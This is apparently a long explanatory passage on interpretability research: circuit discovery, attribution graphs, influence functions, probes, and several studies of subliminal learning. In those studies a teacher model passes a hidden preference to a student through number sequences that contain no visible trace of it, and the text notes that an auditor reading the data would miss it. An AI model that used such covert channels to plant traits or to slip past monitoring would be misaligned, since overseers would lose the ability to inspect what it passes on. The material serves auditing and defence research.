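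| Two Duplicate Token heads and two Induction heads | Patching their route into the S-Inhibition heads' values reduced the preference. | From the second "John", they attend to the first one or to the word after it. They also respond to repetition in strings of random tokens. |

The heads that detect repetition could be passing on which name appeared twice or where it first appeared, and the middle column alone doesn't distinguish the two. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences in which only one had changed. Changing only the position reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect, so the signal from these heads is mostly about position.

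Knowing what the heads do also let the researchers predict an error. If the model finds the answer by eliminating repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

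Their full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their average outputs on sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original performance, a measure called faithfulness. But the experiment left the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains how the heads move information about names, but not everything the model needs to answer.

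### Automated circuit search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Barez and colleagues describe several automated methods, which treat heads and MLP layers as nodes in a network and look for a small set of connections that preserves the behaviour. ACDC starts at the output, patches each connection in turn and deletes it if the output barely changes, which takes a separate run for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all the connections at once with the gradient approximation and keeps the highest-scoring ones. EAP-IG refines this by taking the gradient at several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs, as integrated gradients does. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed.

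A common formula for faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If these give 4, 3 and −4, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875.

Circuits have no natural point of completion, so researchers choose a cut-off. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies EAP-IG to four open models with up to 4 billion parameters and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. A higher cut-off would add connections.

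*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has one track for finding circuits and another for locating specific concepts. The circuit track avoids having to choose one circuit size by measuring faithfulness at ten, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of its scores, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so zero is best. The table gives some of these distances for the indirect-object task and for multiple-choice science questions.

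| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

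This version of EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models, and on Qwen it did much worse than its approximation. The paper suggests two reasons: exact patching was run on too few examples, and testing connections one at a time poorly predicts the effect of changing many together.

The distance gives equal weight to every circuit size, so circuits with less than 5% of the connections, the ones a person might be able to read, make up only a twentieth of the range. At 5%, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports much weaker results for EAP on GPT-2. A circuit found on indirect-object sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on similar sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. These low scores seem to come from the search at least as much as from any failure to generalise, because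 a circuit found on the three-person sentences did even worse on them, at −0.85.

The circuit with the higher faithfulness score can also be the wrong one to choose. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on prompts held back from the search. In one group of these misranked pairs, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That figure leaves out the pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly, so it is not the average loss from relying on the score.

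### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are large units that take part in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, builds circuits from features instead. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder reads the residual stream and learns to reproduce the output of the MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

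The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and its features affect one another linearly.

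An attribution graph draws these effects. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the total weight of the linear routes between them. With an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, the edge is 1.5. A feature's input is the sum of the edges that lead to it.

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may still remain.

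As with an SAE, someone still has to label the features. Researchers can draw on the texts that activate a feature most, the output tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. They also grouped related features by hand, because no automated method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but when the model had to produce an acronym, only the word's first letter mattered. The algorithm supplies a candidate for S in the pair (S, τ), and the labels and groups are a proposed τ.

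*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a shortcut that skipped "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap supports the label as well as the location because it produced the specific answer the label predicts. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

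The published graphs are successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason it didn't work more often is that it freezes attention, so a graph shows what information a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended there. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, so an attribution graph would leave out that step.

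The replacement model may also reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues found that changing a feature had similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the effects differed more in later layers. The graphs are therefore hypotheses to test on the original model.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released the method for open models, so outside groups can now run these tests too. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, report in a joint review that replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that error nodes sometimes blocked the important paths. Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. The graphs show lookup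 tables instead, possibly because transcoders are not trained to preserve geometry.

### Why a location can mislead

Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over their function. An auditor who saw only that 5% drop would probably conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter.

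This kind of self-repair is usually less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 1.0 to a logit lowers the logit by only 0.3, so the head is still detectable but its contribution is underestimated.

Redundancy also allows an incomplete circuit to pass the faithfulness test. If two copies of a mechanism run side by side and either is enough, a circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked that the two performed alike. Their circuit passed when they chose heads at random or by type. When they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 87% of the original logit difference.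 A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, but was easier to prove incomplete.

The results of patching also depend on the corrupted prompt, because patching can only detect components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the components that handle the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces those that handle language. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

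The way researchers corrupt the prompt can affect which components appear to matter, and how much. Some swap the key words, while others add random noise to the numbers that encode them. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where earlier work with noise had found a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. On the indirect-object task, the two approaches picked out different heads, and noise made a normally helpful head appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because noise can put the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

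A well-chosen pair of prompts can narrow down what a component represents while locating it. Suppose that, for the refusing model, the clean prompt is a toxic request that names a demographic group and the corrupted prompt is a harmless request that names nobody. Patching will find components that respond to either difference, leaving it unclear whether a given component detects toxicity or the group's name. If both prompts name the group but only one is toxic, patching should no longer pick out components that only detect the name.

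### What a location is good for

Barez and colleagues conclude that finding the module, layer or subspace behind a behaviour does not explain its mechanism, because it doesn't show how the model computes or represents the relevant information. They look to finer analysis, such as circuit discovery, to show this. But few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

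The survey still calls localisation a useful starting point. Arditi and colleagues, for example, searched across layers and token positions to find where a refusal direction worked best, and some methods for editing facts use patching to choose which layers to change. Localisation also makes identification more practical. In GPT-2 small, path patching narrowed the search from 144 heads to three that strongly favoured the right name. Wang and colleagues could then examine what these heads attended to, guess that they copied names, and test the guess.

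## Which training examples mattered

Patching can show that an attention head carries the signal for a refusal, but the head has that role only because of the model's training data. Data attribution is the search for the training examples behind a behaviour. An example's influence is how the output would change if developers left the example out, or gave it more weight, and trained the model again.

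The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, although results also vary randomly between runs. A language model may have hundreds of millions of training examples, so most methods instead estimate these effects from a single trained model.

### Influence functions

Barez and colleagues derive the standard estimate, the influence function, as follows. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ predicts example z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example, z_m, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

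average loss + ε L(z_m, θ).

At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum must be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the shift small in directions where the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place. The chain rule then gives the effect on any output M, such as the probability of a refusal:

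influence of z_m = −∇M(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

For example, a model with a single parameter θ might predict θx for an input x. Its three training examples all have x = 1, their correct answers y are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is ½(θx − y)². Training sets θ to the mean of the answers, 3, so for a query with x = 2 the model outputs 6. The influence of the third example on this output is minus the product of the output's gradient (2), the inverse curvature (1) and the gradient of the example's loss (3 − 6 = −3), which gives 6.

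Removing one of three examples is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of −1/3, so the formula predicts that the output will fall by 2, from 6 to 4. Retraining on the other two examples gives θ = 1.5 and an output of 3. The formula underestimates the change because a third of the data is a lot to remove. With 1,000 such examples, it would underestimate the change by only 0.1%.

The assumptions behind this derivation often fail for large networks. Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and the Hessian often has no stable inverse. Newer versions replace the Hessian with a related matrix and add a small constant along its diagonal to make it invertible. This matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to store. EK-FAC, a common approximation, builds on a method that treats each layer separately and represents its part of the matrix with two smaller ones.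 For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two smaller matrices hold 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.

### Retraining, trajectories and word-for-word matches

Other methods estimate the counterfactual more directly. Datamodels, which Barez and colleagues also describe, trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts each model's output from which examples were in its subset. An example's coefficient measures its influence. TRAK needs less computation because it treats a trained model as approximately linear and averages over a few training runs.

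TracIn instead follows the course of training. If a step of gradient descent with learning rate η uses example z, the loss on a query falls by roughly

η ∇L(query) · ∇L(z).

TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints of the model. It needs no Hessian, but it can miss what happened between checkpoints.

OLMoTrace searches the training data for the longest passages that match the model's output word for word, but doesn't estimate their influence. In a short biography of Celine Dion, for example, it finds stock phrases about her early career. This works well for text the model has memorised, but it can't explain how a model combined many sources into a translation or a poem. A match also doesn't show that the model would have written anything different without that passage.

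*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages closest in meaning to an output. According to the paper, this doesn't estimate the effect of removing a passage, because the matrix inverse needed for that estimate is infeasible to compute at the paper's scale.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's knowledge of a fact comes from the passages that state it. They used a model with 8 billion parameters, all 365 million passages of its training data, and 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared several ways of retrieving passages. BM25, a classic search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Gecko compares texts by meaning. TrackStar, which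 the paper introduced, is a gradient-based influence score, scaled so that passages with unusually large gradients don't dominate.

Chang and colleagues used mean reciprocal rank to measure how high in the results the first passage that states the fact appears. It is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

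| Passages chosen by | Rank score, Wikipedia sentences | Rise in probability (points) | Rank score, full training data | Rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Annotations marking sentences that state the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer more. Even sentences annotated as stating the fact had less effect than TrackStar's choices. The influence test favours gradient methods, because one extra training step is close to what their scores estimate. The test also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out of training altogether. TrackStar found more passages that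 state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the passages that influence an answer and those that state the fact may overlap more in stronger models.

Some influential passages make sense on reflection. For a question about one man's native language, a top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the first name. But for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an unrelated podcast announcement.

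The list of passages doesn't show what the model learned from them. The passage about the other Alemayehu could have taught the model something about a person, a first name or a country, and someone has to work out which. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn that people who read the top examples may miss patterns or see what they expect to see. Reading the examples is sometimes enough, as when mistranslated training data explains why a model switches languages, but in other cases it reveals nothing.

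### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model from data that shows no sign of the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment on open models:

1. The teacher is a chat model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that tells it to love an animal, such as wolves. It receives sequences like "378, 232, 489, 550" and continues them with more three-digit numbers.
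2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers keep 10,000 valid examples.
3. The student is a copy of the same model without the teacher's prompt. It trains on these examples.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that contain the animal's name.

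With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. This count excludes the students that named the wolverine. We can identify the cause without an attribution method, because the student trained only on the file of numbers. But a person who reads all 10,000 sequences will find nothing about wolves.

The effect is fragile. The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can use. Transfer of the wolf preference peaked at rank 32 and had almost disappeared at rank 512. It also depended on the student's system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the researchers removed the standard prompt used in its training. A student trained and tested with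 a prompt that named ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

### The role of a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument supposes that the teacher's weights have moved a small distance d from that starting point. On any input, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Suppose the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss and learning rate η. Its weights move by ηJᵀJd, and the dot product of this step with d is

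η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is about wolves or numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its J would also differ, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory covers a single step from the shared starting point and does not guarantee the same alignment later in training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still concludes that a shared start is necessary. It treats a teacher generating numbers as essentially a random network, so only a nearly identical network could recover the same trait from those numbers. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

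In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a preference can transfer from teacher to student without the two models sharing a starting point. They trained thousands of students from small open models and compared each group with students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical gain when it did.

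| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

All four results were statistically significant, so transfer can happen without a shared start, but it is far weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

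Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from that distribution. This artificial data kept 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, compared with 5–36% in the OLMo models. An auditor who compared number frequencies with those of an ordinary model might therefore notice that something was wrong, but could not identify the animal from the frequencies.

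### What the student learns

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a better answer in the activations. They compared the average shift that the trait prompt causes in the teacher's activations with the average shift that training causes in the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

When the researchers removed the teacher's direction while the teacher was writing numbers, but left the prompt in place, students acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the student's direction to the original model produced the trait without any training. Undoing the change along that direction in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the direction explains much, but not all, of the transfer. Across 16 animals, the effect of steering with the teacher's direction predicted which preferences would transfer (correlation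 0.75). Tang and colleagues saw a similar relationship in their models, but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of the teacher's preference.

An auditor with copies of the model from before and after training could calculate the student's direction without knowing anything about the teacher, but would still have to work out what the direction represents.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that it needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it in a small model without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) did the same, using a teacher with a steering vector instead of a prompt. *Regularization Amplifies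 Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training all the weights usually prevents transfer, while LoRA or explicit penalties on how far the model can change may strengthen it. Training all the weights therefore makes subliminal learning less likely but does not always prevent it.

### Testing attribution on the numbers

Influence scores don't depend on what a text means, so they might find data responsible for a behaviour that a reader would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. They ranked the training data by its influence on answers that named the animal when paired with a set of questions, then trained new students on different tenths of the ranking.

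For Qwen2.5-3B and a preference for dogs, the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest had the same effect as the whole dataset. The ranking was less reliable for elephants. Scoring whole sequences instead of tokens usually worked less well, and on OLMo-3-7B it barely worked except for dogs. A simpler score, the cosine similarity between gradients, recovered little of the effect in most settings.

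Divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers, were usually a better guide. Finding them requires other teachers for comparison, which an auditor is unlikely to have if an unknown attacker produced the data. EK-FAC doesn't need those teachers, but its query has to specify the trait, so an auditor would have to suspect a preference for dogs before searching for its source, and the highest-scoring tokens would still be only numbers.

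### Scoring data along a concept

If the auditor has to name a trait anyway, the search can use the model's own representation of it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space for traits such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Kowal and colleagues give their formula for scoring a training example:

score = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

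Here v is the trait's direction, x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model would have given by itself. The function a gives the activation for a prompt and answer. A high score means the training answer expresses more of the trait than the model's own answer does, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues' own method, combines such a direction with the influence function. It sets M in the influence formula to the activation's component along v, so the score measures an example's effect on the concept rather than on the exact wording of one answer. The persona-vector score roughly approximates this score but leaves out the curvature and most of the gradients.

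To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, which covered bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions and faulty maths. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was harmless. They trained models without the examples each method scored highest, or only on those examples, and had a language model rate how "evil" the result was on a scale from 0 to 100. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For insecure code, the paper *Concept Influence* reports a rating of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the subset selected by influence.

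Scores based only on activations did well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions, but became unreliable on the faulty maths. They were much faster than Concept Influence, which took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The persona-vector formula took 142 seconds, and a version that skips the model's own answer took 57.

The paper also groups influential examples by the SAE features active in them. One test answer recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and free-speech law in passing. For this answer, the examples found by ordinary influence functions had features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while those found by Concept Influence had features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. These groups give more information about what the model may have learned, but they depend on the chosen direction and the feature labels. For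 example, if the "evil" direction responds to crude language, the method will find examples with crude language.

### Tracing a real flaw

Those datasets were built to cause harm, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined a flaw that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. It learned this during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one.

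Goodfire, an interpretability company, subtracted the model's activations for refusals from those for harmful answers and averaged the differences into one direction. For each training pair, it subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, then ranked the pairs by their similarity to that direction. Reading the highest-ranked pairs did show what was wrong here, because the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

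Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. Twenty other language models had written the training data, and leaving out data from the worst four reduced harmful responses by 84%. Once the direction was available, scoring the whole dataset with the activation method cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. Both alternatives did better in the test that removed the least data, but the activation method achieved the largest reduction overall.

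These results may not extend to broader behaviours. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested probes, a language-model judge and variants of Goodfire's method on broad behaviours learned in fine-tuning. Removing the data these methods selected often worked less well than removing examples at random. One possible reason is that many different examples teach a broad behaviour, so removing a small share leaves plenty of others that teach it.

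All these methods need a known behaviour to start from. To look for unknown behaviours, Goodfire compared the change in the model's answers on many ordinary prompts with the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in many training pairs, then grouped similar changes and differences together. The groups included changes in formatting, longer greetings and greater compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire doesn't claim that this would have been enough to discover the role of the formatting instruction. One group also linked the newly compliant answers to training pairs that rewarded refusal, which should have taught the model the opposite.

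## Probes: what can be read from the activations

Goodfire could search training data for the source of a flaw because it already had a direction in activation space for the flawed behaviour. A common way to get such a direction is to train a probe to predict a named concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. Accurate predictions do not establish that the activations represent toxicity, because the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies toxicity in the probe's training data. The model may also never use the information that the probe detects.

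### Building a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, private information and other properties. For toxicity, a similar procedure would be:

1. Collect 1,000 requests, half of them toxic, and label the toxic ones 1 and the others 0.
2. Run the language model on each request and save the activation h at one layer, at the last token.
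3. Fit a logistic regression to 70% of the saved activations. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Choose a threshold τ above which the probe will flag a request.
5. Test the probe on the remaining 30%.

The logistic regression has the form

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here w contains one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the request is toxic. If w · h + b is 2, for example, p is 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for a toxic request and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The weights also form a direction in activation space, and TCAV gets its concept directions from a linear classifier like this one.

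Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict the random tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy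 on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost no accuracy but a lot of capacity to memorise. Cutting it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with accuracy at 97.2%.

Two papers question selectivity as a guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no reason to penalise memorisation, and that a simple probe may miss information that is present but harder to extract. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read from a random model, so accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe.

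Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Its controls shuffle the labels among activations at the same position, so a control probe can learn only how often the model succeeds from that position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 comparisons at the main layers.

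### Present but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this to refusal. A probe that predicts refusals supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. Another concept, encoded earlier, might affect both the activations and the refusal.

To find out whether a model uses the information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased it and measured the damage. For a probe with direction w, the erased activation is

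h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so the researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed its directions until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the final layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

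| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, nothing erased | Words right, random directions erased | Words right, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
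| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes identified where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. Yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not reliably correlate with a property's importance to the model.

BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing the boundaries harmed its predictions most in the middle layers. The method can also remove only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove related information by accident. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information is unused, because the model may have another copy of it or another way to reach the same answer.

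*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap using SAE features. The features that a probe weighted most heavily overlapped only weakly with those that most affected a language model's choice between "True" and "False". Ablating the features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while ablating the features in both groups flipped many more of the model's answers.

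### The most readable layer

Researchers can also train a probe at every layer to find the layer where accuracy is highest. The concept is easiest to read there, but that layer may have little influence on the output, so probe accuracy alone doesn't localise the concept.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research study. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. Probes read the other speaker's level of expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise and patched the difference in activations from one into the other. Patching at layer 8 produced 1% of the full effect on the final layer, compared with 86% at layer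 36. The evidence is tentative because it comes from one model and a small set of synthetic conversations, and because the researchers measured the effect with another probe, at a depth where expertise was hard to read.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared probing with steering in three multimodal models. The best layer for steering the models' emotional tone was 7, 10 and 9 layers away from the best layer for probing. Probe accuracy and steering effect were still moderately correlated across layers, between 0.36 and 0.55, so probes could help to narrow the search for the best layer to steer.

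Activations can also affect a model's answer when a probe can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of vision models that count objects, where the activations at an object's position affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count at those positions, but changing the activations there had no effect on the answer, plausibly because attention had already moved the information to the position that produces the answer.

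### Two concepts with the same labels

Suppose an engineer trains a toxicity probe on the refusing model. Every toxic request in the training data happens to name a demographic group, and no harmless request does. Let t be 1 if a request is toxic and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 if it names a group and 0 otherwise. A probe that detects toxicity might compute the score w · h + b as 4t − 2, and a probe that detects groups might compute it as 4g − 2.

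| Request | t | g | Toxicity probe | Group probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: abuse that names a group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training: harmless, names nobody | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Later: abuse that names nobody | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Later: harmless, names a group | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The two probes agree on every training example and on any held-out test drawn from the same data, so the labels give no reason to prefer either one. The choice between them depends on how the activations encode the two concepts and on the penalty that researchers usually put on large weights to prevent overfitting.

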